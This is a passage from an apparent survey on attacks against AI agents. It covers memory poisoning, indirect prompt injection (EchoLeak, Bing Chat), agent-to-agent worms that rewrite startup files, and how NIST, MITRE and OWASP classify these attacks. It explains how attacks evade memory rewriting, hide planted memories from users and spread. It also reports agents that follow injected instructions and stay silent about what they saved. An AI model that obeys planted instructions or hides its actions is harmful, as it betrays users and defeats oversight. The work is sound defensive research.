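AgentPoison's planted text stayed exactly as the attacker wrote it. Many newer memory systems use a language model to pick out the facts worth keeping, reword them and sometimes split one message into several entries. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called *MemPoison* for such systems. (The benchmark of the same name is separate work by Gao and colleagues.)

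Wang and colleagues first adapted AgentPoison for an attacker who could only talk to the agent, and ran it against a personal, a medical and a financial assistant. It succeeded in 43% to 72% of triggered queries with a plain database that stored text unchanged, 6% to 31% with a memory system called A-Mem, and at most 2% with two others, LangMem and Mem0. The memory software often discarded the trigger phrase as noise, stored it separately from the malicious content or reworded it, so the later query no longer matched.

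Wang and colleagues found similar problems with MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. MINJA's attacker has no access to the database and is just another user of an agent with a shared memory. The attacker asks a series of ordinary-looking questions that lead the agent to record faulty reasoning, which it reuses when a victim asks something similar. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, MINJA succeeded in at most 14% of triggered queries on LangMem and Mem0. It was also conspicuous. With the plain database, it cut the personal assistant's accuracy on normal questions from 93% to 46%, because the assistant kept retrieving poisoned entries for those questions too.

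A study of health-record agents by Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) described MINJA's original test conditions as idealised. They found MINJA much less effective when the memory already contained legitimate records, as one would expect if planted entries have to compete with them for a place in the top $k$.

Wang and colleagues had a rival attack to promote, so they may not have shown the older ones at their best, but the reasons the older attacks failed follow from how the memory software works. Their own attack avoids these failures by joining the trigger and the false claim in one coherent statement and by making the trigger look like a name, which rewriting usually leaves unchanged. With one poisoned entry among 2,000 genuine ones, it succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across the three memory systems and had little effect on normal answers. Rewriting therefore protects mainly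 against attackers who haven't planned for it.

The attack's success also depends on which model writes to memory. When a separate memory system saved the entries and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered the queries, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, where Claude decided what to save, it succeeded 12% of the time, mainly because Claude seldom saved the entry. These results suggest that a cautious model protects memory best when it controls what is saved. However, the two tests used different material, and some other models did worse in Hermes, so the results don't show that a model should always manage its own memory.

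A separate memory writer can also help, depending on what it reads. In *Hidden in Memory*, the writer received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document containing the attack, so malicious content had to get into the answer to reach the memory. For GPT-5.5, this cut the share of action-changing entries that were saved from 91.5% to 46.5%. The results varied widely with the model used as the writer. Averaged across six assistants, the share of attacks saved ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

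A rule can also be split across several entries. Gao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who mentions on separate occasions that a firm has two environments for deploying software, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain address. Each remark is plausible alone, and the agent sends the firm's software to the attacker only if it later retrieves and combines them. Across ten models with no defences, attacks split this way produced the attacker's intended answer in 52% of cases, compared with 45% for a single false entry and 77% for a dormant entry, which waits for a particular context. Nothing screened the entries in these runs, so the advantage of dormant entries can't come only from evading filters.

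The benchmark also supports the finding that rewriting weakens attacks. Memory systems that stored whole messages were the easiest to corrupt, while those that split messages into separate facts were harder to corrupt. Text from tools or other agents did more damage than text from the user.

### From a saved note to a harmful action

The chance that one attempt succeeds is a product:

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieve})$$

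Suppose the accounts assistant saves the stranger's note 95% of the time. When a supplier changes banks, the search finds a saved note 40% of the time, and the model follows a note it is shown 30% of the time. With these invented rates, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time ($0.95 \times 0.40 \times 0.30$). A paper that measured only the first step could report a 95% success rate for the same attack.

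However, the 11% applies to a single change of bank, and the note stays in memory. Over ten changes, the chance that at least one invoice goes out rises to about 69% if the occasions are independent. They probably aren't, because if one supplier's email fails to retrieve the note, the next may well fail too.

MPBench shows how much the steps can differ. Dash and colleagues measured how often a malicious entry was saved and then, among the saved entries, how often one influenced a later session. (The second figure combines retrieval and action.) Multiplying the two gives the overall rate:

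| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Used once saved | Overall | Hermes: saved | Used once saved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | under 1% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Invented past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
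| Poisoned skill | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

The delayed command tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes". On OpenClaw, it got an entry into memory nearly four times as often as a direct command did, but the two had almost the same overall success rate. Hermes used saved entries much more often than OpenClaw did, which Dash and colleagues attribute to Hermes copying its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieved entries only when the model ran a search. The tests simplified real use because attacks by email or web page arrived in a block of text labelled as outside data, and the agent didn't have to fetch them.

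The headline figure of 99.8% from *Hidden in Memory* is also a write rate, for false beliefs and preferences on GPT-5.5. For attacks meant to change an agent's actions, the overall rate on related tasks ranged from 3% to 66% across models. The steps need separate figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, saved only 6.5% of these entries when it managed its own memory, but acted on 60% of those placed in its context during a related task. Its caution would therefore protect a user whose memory was already poisoned much less than the write rate suggests.

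The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already worked in their tests and repeated them by hand on the ChatGPT and Claude websites. On each site, 24 of the 25 wrote the false memory. This confirms that the commercial products have the weakness, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would work, because the researchers used only attacks that had already succeeded.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test. MemGhost, a model trained for the task, writes a single email to plant a chosen false memory. The attacker gets one attempt and no feedback. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of having done so, and acted on it in a new session. When the agent checked its inbox on a schedule, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's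 Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to check the inbox, the rates were 75% and 48%.

The attack sometimes failed mainly because the agent did not conceal it. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98% of the cases where a user was present, but the full attack succeeded in only 21%, because the model tended to explain its reasoning in its replies. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, asking the agent to report what it had checked and done reduced full success from 75% to under 2%. The agent still saved the memory in 68% of cases, but its report usually revealed this. The report helps only if the user reads it and deletes the entry.

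These results are far above those in MPBench, although both studies tested OpenClaw. One reason is that the MemGhost team wrote 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which the false memory, when placed directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, changed the agent's behaviour. The 87.5% applies only to false memories already known to work on that system. The team also trained MemGhost to favour files that the agent loads in every session, so the agent does not have to find the false memory by searching. This is closely related to an injection that rewrites an agent's startup files. MPBench used a different model and attacks that nobody had optimised in this way. Neither result is a good estimate of an ordinary criminal's success rate, but the difference shows how much an attacker can gain from practising on a copy of the agent.

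### Attempts on real assistants

Companies already try to write to the memories of other people's AI assistants, mostly to advertise. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Many were behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

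This is an explicit write, but it reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so a defence that distrusts only documents and web pages would let it through. Some of the prompts were also conditional. One told the assistant to treat a financial blog as the place to go for questions about cryptocurrency and finance, so it would take effect only when the user raised those subjects. Its structure is close to that of a memory-level backdoor, although its purpose is promotion. Microsoft found free tools for adding such buttons to a website, one marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

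Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the instructions or how many users received worse advice. It noted that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. All the companies involved were legitimate businesses, including one security vendor.

Security researchers have demonstrated more hostile versions on real products. Dash and colleagues cite 2025 work by Johann Rehberger on Google's Gemini and by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on Amazon Bedrock. Cisco has described MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

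Most of these attacks affect one person's assistant at a time, but shared memory could let a single attack reach many people. Wang and colleagues point to Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for the workplace chat program Slack, which serves everyone in a channel and keeps one memory for all of them. In such a system, a message from one member or from a stolen account could influence what the agent later tells the others. Matsuoka likewise thinks that private memory limits the scale of an attack, and that shared stores and synchronised profiles could let it spread further. If the invoice note sat in a memory shared by every office of a large company, one email would be enough to expose all of them.

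## When does an injected instruction stop being transient?

In the email version of the invoice case, the impostor's white text works because the assistant reads it. The attack doesn't alter the model or its memory, so nothing remains in the assistant after the session closes. But an injected instruction can also stay in the conversation, remain in a mailbox, spread to another agent or be saved in a file that the agent loads at every start, and only some of these outcomes change the agent itself.

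### Why a clean model follows a stranger's instruction

The developer's instructions and a stranger's text reach a language model through the same channel, so the model has to determine mostly from the text itself which instructions to follow. An injection can therefore succeed without any hidden rule in the weights. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which someone types part of a database command into a web form, for example in place of a name, and the database runs it.

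In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison with SQL injection understates the danger. SQL injection usually harms only the database, whereas an injected prompt can use any tool or permission the application has. They accept the comparison's account of the cause, so it helps explain why prompt injection works but is a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

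In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is usually the victim. The invoice email is an indirect injection, so its sender needs no account with the firm's assistant. A single malicious web page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it.

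### From Bing Chat to the models of 2026

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, when most examples were direct. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat and mock assistants they had built on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email and note-taking. In one test, a hidden prompt told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't tell it what to say. A researcher played a journalist, and the chatbot asked friendly questions about the journalist's work until it had a name, then offered a link with the name encoded in it. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety rules), but similar text worked when it came from a web page.

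Greshake and colleagues also anticipated attacks that spread or persist. One mock assistant forwarded a malicious email to the user's contacts. Another saved part of an injection in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it followed the injected instruction to talk like a pirate again. The researchers gave the mock assistants prepared material, so the tests show that such attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

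Developers now train models to resist injection, and some publish the results. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

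In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, down from 2.09% with Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, notes a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection.

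Models differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Matsuoka cites an older evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, in which injected text led DeepSeek R1-0528 to try to send login details to an attacker in 37% of relevant runs. The average for agents running GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 was 4%. These figures include attempts that the agent's tools blocked.

Even a low rate gives a persistent attacker a reasonable chance. If each attempt has a 3.77% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

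$$1 - (1 - 0.0377)^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Real attempts are rarely independent, and OpenAI's percentages come from its own test environments, so these figures don't give the probability of a breach at a particular firm. But an agent that reads strangers' emails all day gives an attacker many opportunities.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack that could steal a company's internal data without altering the model's weights or the agent's memory. Researchers at Aim Labs found in January 2025 that an outsider could carry it out by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open. If the employee asked an ordinary question and the search retrieved the email, the attack worked without the employee clicking on anything.

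*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack combined several weaknesses. The email read like a normal request to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through. Copilot then placed the outsider's text in the same context as the company's private information. It followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer that included a web address with sensitive details encoded in it. Copilot's filter for outside links missed the address because of its format. The employee's software automatically tried to load the address as an image, and a trusted Microsoft service passed the request to the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

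Several of these weaknesses were in ordinary software, not in the model. If images had not loaded automatically, for instance, the attacker would have needed the employee to click the link.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to Matsuoka. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published the details, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, but this is debatable because Brodt and colleagues list earlier demonstrations of data theft from Bing Chat in 2023 and Slack AI in 2024. All of these were researchers' demonstrations, so EchoLeak is strong evidence that a deployed product was vulnerable, but not that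 an actual theft occurred.

### Four ways to outlast a turn

"Transient" describes what an injection leaves in the agent, not how long the malicious page or email exists. There are four common ways for an injection to have effects beyond the turn in which the agent reads it.

The simplest way for an injected instruction to persist is to remain in the conversation history. The harness sends earlier messages to the model again with each new one, so an instruction the agent read an hour ago may still be in its context. Greshake and colleagues found that models usually kept following an injection for the rest of the session. Brodt and colleagues describe injections that take effect only when the user says something like "thanks". Such an instruction is latent, like a backdoor, but it isn't durable, because starting a new conversation removes it unless the harness has already copied it into long-term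 memory.

An injection can also recur because its source stays online. If an accounts assistant visits a malicious web page every Monday, it may misbehave every Monday, even though it is clean for the rest of the week. The firm could easily mistake this for a backdoor with a date trigger, although the instruction persists on the page rather than in the agent's own state.

An email stored in a mailbox is harder to classify. Brodt and colleagues classify EchoLeak as "retrieval-dependent persistence" because the email could stay in the mailbox until a search brought it into the context, like a poisoned entry in a retrieval database. But Copilot only came across the email while answering a question and never saved the text in its own records, so EchoLeak still fits better with transient injection. Even so, as with a poisoned database, starting a new session isn't enough if the next search can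 find the email again.

The agent's output can also carry the instruction to another agent. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this with a worm called Morris-II. A malicious email contained a prompt that made an email assistant reveal private data and copy the prompt into its outgoing message. That message then entered the database that the recipient's assistant searched when it wrote emails. When that assistant retrieved the message, it could repeat the process with someone else.

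The assistant that sends the message need not change, but the recipient's database now contains a lasting copy of the prompt. Matsuoka notes that the worm can spread only if assistants index incoming mail, retrieve the malicious message and reproduce the prompt closely enough in their replies. Cohen and colleagues tested the worm among email assistants in an experiment, and Matsuoka found no evidence of an outbreak in public email.

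The agent may write the injected instruction to a file that it loads at startup. The instruction then persists in the agent's own state and returns in every new session, even if nobody sees the original message again.

### From a chat message to a startup file

OpenClaw, one of the agents in the memory tests described earlier, keeps its personality and working procedures in text files. It loads these files into its system prompt at the start of each session without checking who wrote them. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether one infected agent could persuade another to add malicious instructions to such a file. The infected agent shared a web page, recommended an add-on skill or sent the instructions directly in a group chat. If the other agent complied, it would carry out the attacker's command the next time it started and pass the instructions on to others in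 the chat.

In one run, an infected agent, Alice, welcomed a newcomer, Bob, and asked it to add some setup steps to its file. Bob treated this as a routine request and added them. Within two minutes, Bob was giving the same steps to another newcomer, Carol. Bob had permission to edit its own file, so the steps spread without a software exploit, and no hidden rule in the weights was involved.

The team ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of three routes, three malicious commands and five models. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the instructions, carried out the command after a restart and then passed the instructions on during a routine exchange. The success rate was 63% overall, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. The add-on skill was the most effective route, at 82%. The attacking agent could make up to three attempts of eight turns each, and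 the repeat attempts helped considerably. Against Kimi-K2.5, the first attempt worked only 22% of the time.

In a separate test, the instructions were still in the startup file after five restarts in all 90 infections. The agents carried out the malicious command at 78% to 90% of restarts on average, depending on the route. By this stage, the injection was no longer transient, but it wasn't a backdoor in the strict sense either, because the command was meant to run at every start without waiting for a special condition.

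When Zhang and colleagues blocked the system commands that the attack relied on, the malicious command never ran, but 75% of agents still saved the instructions and 70% still passed them on, so an agent could look harmless while infecting others. When they instead ran all the tools in a sandbox, a disposable environment cut off from the agent's real files, there were no full infections. Any change to the startup file disappeared with the sandbox.

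OpenClaw already includes this sandbox option, but none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read enabled it. Files posted on GitHub may not be typical of all installations, so the overall rate of use is unknown.

Written warnings worked less well. Even an explicit rule against changing startup files at a stranger's request only reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. The agents often read the warning and the malicious steps in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed the steps because they were more specific. This is the same shared-channel problem, but the attacker's text now sits among the agent's own instructions.

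Persistence also helps an attack to spread, because each infected agent can keep contacting others until somebody cleans it. Zhang and colleagues modelled this mathematically. In the early stages, when nearly every agent is still clean, their assumptions imply that the number of infected agents changes in each round by a factor of about

$$(1 + kp)(1 - \gamma)$$

Here $k$ is the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts per round, $p$ is the chance of infecting each one, and $\gamma$ is the share of infected agents that people clean up per round. With five contacts, a 63% success rate and 5% cleaned up, the number of infected agents nearly quadruples each round. With one contact and half of the infected agents cleaned up, the number is multiplied by only about 0.8 each round, and the outbreak dies out. The researchers assumed the figure of five contacts rather than measuring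 it, so the example illustrates the danger but is not a forecast.

The experiment also left out much of what might slow a real outbreak, such as other messages in the chat and people who notice a strange request. It included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the tests above, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models followed only a small share of injected instructions, but the MemGhost emails described earlier planted lasting false memories in agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

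Hermes has the same weakness as OpenClaw. An adapted version of AgentWorm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes, even though Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands and loads their full text only when it needs them. The original versions of the attack failed the scan every time, so the researchers had to reword them.

### Injection as the first stage of an attack

Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" has become too broad, because people use it for everything from a rude chatbot reply to a self-spreading worm. They propose the name "promptware" for malicious prompts that behave like malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

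1. Initial access: the malicious text enters the model's context through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to ignore its safety rules or the developer's restrictions, often through a jailbreak.
3. Reconnaissance: the compromised model looks for useful files, tools and permissions.
4. Persistence: the text remains somewhere that can bring it back into a later context.
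5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the agent does what the attacker ultimately wanted, such as stealing data or money.

An attack can skip or combine stages, but command and control depends on persistence because the agent has to keep returning to the attacker for instructions. In a 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, for example, an injection saved an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to check a public web page repeatedly for new commands. The attacker could then change what ChatGPT did without injecting it again.

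Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 had four or five stages, and none had more. The three cases from 2023 had two or three stages, while 15 of the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 had at least four. Applications gained more tools and permissions over this period, which gave attackers more to exploit. But most of the cases were researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish increasingly elaborate ones, so the trend is weak evidence of how often criminals use such attacks.

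In this scheme, "persistence" also covers attacks that don't change the agent itself. The table of cases marks 17 attacks as persistent. In nine of them, including EchoLeak and Morris-II, the text stayed in emails, documents or similar material until the application retrieved it. Only six placed it in memory or settings that the application would load without a search. The other two relied on a code repository and on a single long session. An investigator who reads that an attack was persistent therefore still needs to find out where the text was stored.

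A developer who fails to stop an injection can still prevent most of the harm, which is the best argument for treating injection as a first stage. An application can ask the user before it saves a memory, give the agent fewer tools for each task or check whether an outgoing message copies suspicious text from an incoming one. In the AgentWorm tests, for example, the sandbox prevented the models' mistakes from lasting into the next session, although it did not make the models better at detecting malicious requests.

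## How do existing threat taxonomies sort the three, and which cases fit none?

After the firm in the invoice example finds the cause of its leak, its security team will probably label the incident using a public catalogue of attacks. The best-known catalogues for AI come from the US standards institute NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). None sorts attacks mainly by where the malicious rule is located, so the same stored note about invoices counts as prompt injection in one and memory poisoning in another. Some ways of planting a lasting rule also do not count as weight backdoors, memory-level backdoors or transient prompt injection.

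### What each catalogue sorts by

Vassilev and colleagues, whose taxonomy NIST published in March 2025, classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. By stage, they mainly separate attacks on training from attacks on a model in use. The attacker's goal may be to disrupt a service, make it misbehave, extract private information or get round the limits on its use. One attack can serve several goals, so indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under three.

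A weight backdoor can carry two NIST labels. Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) describes what the attacker plants, and model poisoning (NISTAML.051) describes one way to deliver it, by offering other developers a malicious model to build on. The firm's downloaded bookkeeping model would count as both.

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. In the memory version of the invoice case, the stranger's email would count as prompt injection (AML.T0051) and the note it left behind as context poisoning (AML.T0080). According to MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, attackers use context poisoning to change an agent's behaviour persistently. Its two sub-techniques are Memory, for text that the agent keeps across sessions, and Thread, for text that stays in one conversation. MITRE's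 *Memory* notes that attackers can plant memories through direct or indirect prompt injection, so an analyst who uses ATLAS properly would record both the injection and the poisoned memory.

OWASP ranks risks for people who build applications. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and a new edition of its older Top 10 for LLM Applications followed in August 2026. The two lists now have separate scopes, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions.

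A vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking in OWASP's LLM list, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents determines the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on the incident record alone. OWASP argues that developers already defend heavily against it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that few criminals use the method or that few victims notice it. In any case, a high rank isn't evidence about what caused a particular incident.

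The table gives the closest match for each kind. Several matches are only approximate because the catalogues were not written to answer the same question.

| Kind | NIST (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP LLM list (2026) | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight backdoor | Backdoor poisoning (.023); model poisoning (.051) if the attacker supplies the model | Backdoored or manipulated model (AML.T0018); poisoned training data (AML.T0020) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05); Supply Chain (LLM04) if it arrives in a downloaded model | No entry of its own; closest is Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
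| Memory-level backdoor | No entry for agent memory; a poisoned knowledge base counts as indirect prompt injection (.015) | Context poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000); retrieval poisoning (AML.T0070) | Prompt Injection (LLM01), which now covers persistence in memory; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) for retrieval | Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| Transient prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection (.015); direct prompt injection (.018) | Prompt injection (AML.T0051); context poisoning: Thread, if the text stays in the conversation | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |

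OWASP numbers can change meaning between editions, so a number is ambiguous without its year. LLM04 was Data and Model Poisoning in the 2025 edition and is Supply Chain in the 2026 edition. LLM07 has meant insecure plugins, then leaked system prompts and, since August, misinformation.

### Where the catalogues disagree

The taxonomies disagree most over poisoned databases. Vassilev and colleagues put them under indirect prompt injection, alongside hidden text in web pages and self-spreading emails. This makes sense in a scheme that gives weight to the attacker's capabilities, because all of these attacks require control of something the model will read. But it puts an email that works once in the same category as a planted document that the agent might retrieve for years.

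The NIST taxonomy also has no entry for an agent's own memory. It mentions memory only as a feature of some agents, in a short section on agents that describes the research as early-stage. Most of the experiments on agent memory described earlier came out after the taxonomy, so the gap partly reflects its age.

OWASP's agentic list comes much closer to the distinction between durable and transient. Its introduction in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes memory poisoning (ASI06) as changing behaviour "long after the initial interaction", and gives EchoLeak, the single-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as its example of goal hijacking (ASI01). However, OWASP's LLM list now counts persistence in memory as part of prompt injection. The two lists have different scopes, so they don't contradict each other, but the team that builds an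 assistant and the team that monitors it could easily file the same poisoned note under different headings.

In ATLAS, MITRE puts a malicious message that persists within one conversation (the Thread sub-technique) under the same number, AML.T0080, as a poisoned memory. If an incident report gives only this number, the reader can't tell whether starting a new chat would have been enough to remove the malicious instructions.

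Academic usage varies even more. AgentPoison calls its attack a backdoor, although the attack never changes the model's weights. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) first describes backdoors in language models as the result of poisoned data or weights, but then treats backdoor attacks on agents as another name for indirect prompt injection. It uses "RAG backdoor" for a poisoned document in a retrieval database. In its tests, such a document could make 15 of 18 models run malware, and a direct instruction from the user could make 17 of 18 do so. All 18 were ordinary models, so a reader who took "backdoor" to mean altered weights would misread the first result.

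*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than thirty attack techniques, puts memory poisoning under "model compromise" and retrieval poisoning under "system and privacy attacks". This separates two attacks that work in much the same way and groups memory poisoning with weight backdoors.

### What a single label leaves out

These differences matter when the label determines the response. If the accounts firm classifies the stranger's note as indirect prompt injection, the obvious response is to block the sender and improve the email filter, which leaves the note in memory. If the firm uses only OWASP's agentic list, it will think to check the memory, but no entry on that list is specifically about weights. ATLAS would help the firm describe the attacker's steps well, but only if someone had already worked them out.

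Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes a similar complaint about sorting by type of attack. The survey describes two real incidents that would both count as insecure plugin design under an older OWASP list. In one, a tool server secretly copied users' outgoing emails to an outsider. In the other, a project file could make GitHub's coding assistant run an attacker's code. Checking the components a firm installs would help with the first, but the second calls for isolating what the tools return.

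Chu's alternative is a grid. One side has seven layers of an agent system, from the model to the logs and rules that hold it to account. The other side classifies attacks by the delay between planting and harm:

- T1: the harm occurs in the same run of the model.
- T2: the harm occurs later in the same session.
- T3: the attacker writes to persistent memory in one session, and the harm occurs in another.
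- T4: the delay doesn't depend on sessions at all, either because the rule sits in the weights or another supplied component, or because the agent drifts into bad behaviour with no planted rule.

Of the published schemes, Chu's grid matches the three kinds most closely. Transient injections are T1 or T2, memory-level backdoors are T3, and weight backdoors are T4. The grid also accounts for text that lingers in a conversation, which ATLAS groups with memory. Chu sorted 116 papers into the grid without a second person checking the choices, so the counts in each cell are rough, but the categories don't depend on them.

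Chu's survey also offers a proof of a stronger claim, that a defence at one layer has no power to detect an attack at another, but this is harder to accept. The proof assumes that the defence has access only to its own layer and that the malicious material changes nothing there. But a backdoor is meant to change what the agent does, so a check on outgoing emails might stop the invoice in all three versions of the case without access to the rule. The weaker conclusion, that a defence can't inspect material it never receives, is still useful for deciding where to put one.

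OWASP (2026) has expanded the mappings from its LLM list to the NIST and MITRE schemes and to its own agentic list. These mappings help people translate labels, but they can't supply details that nobody recorded. A useful incident record would state separately how the rule got in, where it stayed and what activated it, whichever taxonomy it uses.

### Rules in the harness

The three kinds also don't cover an attack that puts a lasting rule in the harness without changing the weights or the agent's memory.

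Skills are the hardest of these cases to classify. A skill that Hermes writes from its own experience is a form of memory. A skill that a user installs from a public site, sometimes packaged with scripts, is more like software, although the model may read the same words in both cases. *Development-time threats*, part of another OWASP guide, covers skills and plugins. That category suits installed skills better than those an agent can write during normal use.

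A tool description is the text a model reads to learn what a tool does and how to call it. The harness usually supplies it in every session that uses the tool, so a malicious instruction in it arrives anew each time, as an injection does, but the agent doesn't have to open an email or visit a page. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) classes altered descriptions, along with hidden changes to the tool's code or output, as a way to persist. If the description comes from somebody else's server, clearing the agent's memory doesn't change it, so the firm has to disconnect the tool or get its owner to correct the text.

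A startup hook is a command that the harness runs automatically, for example whenever a session begins. The model may not be involved, whereas most of the attacks described so far work by influencing what a model decides to do. A more cautious model might refuse a malicious instruction in a skill, but it can't refuse a command that the harness runs without consulting it.

In July 2025, an attacker got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon's Q extension, which adds an AI agent to a code editor. The prompt was an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the code kept the prompt from running. The prompt had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor, but it came with the extension, so emptying the agent's memory or changing its model would not have removed it.

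Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as their example of tool misuse (ASI02). That category covers the damage the agent would have done with its tools, but not how the prompt reached users, which was through a trusted update. A firm that responded only by restricting its agent's tools could install the next bad update just as easily.

Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages in May 2026, used the harness differently, adding startup hooks to the settings of AI coding agents so that opening the agent could run the worm again. The agent was mainly a convenient place for ordinary malware to hide. Matsuoka notes that malicious code can install itself, run and spread without a model generating anything, and says that both package worms and persistence in an agent's own state have already occurred in real incidents.

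One attack can also leave a rule in several places. In Cisco's MemoryTrap research, a developer copied a project and Claude Code suggested installing the packages it needed. If the developer agreed, malicious content could reach the agent's persistent memory, its global hooks and, through the memory, its system prompt. Anthropic responded by no longer putting user memories into the system prompt, which closed the most powerful route. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the ASI06 entry who works at Cisco classifies the whole case as memory and context poisoning. A team that saw only the label "memory poisoning" might clear the memory but leave a malicious hook in place.

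### Rules that arrive in a model file

A model download usually includes more than the weights, and some of the other material can change what the model does.

A chat template is a small program, supplied with many open models, that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the format the model expects. It runs every time the model does. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) showed that an attacker could take a legitimate model, alter only the template and upload the result to a public repository. When the altered template finds a trigger phrase in the conversation, it adds hidden instructions before the text reaches the model. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the model or control the computer it runs on.

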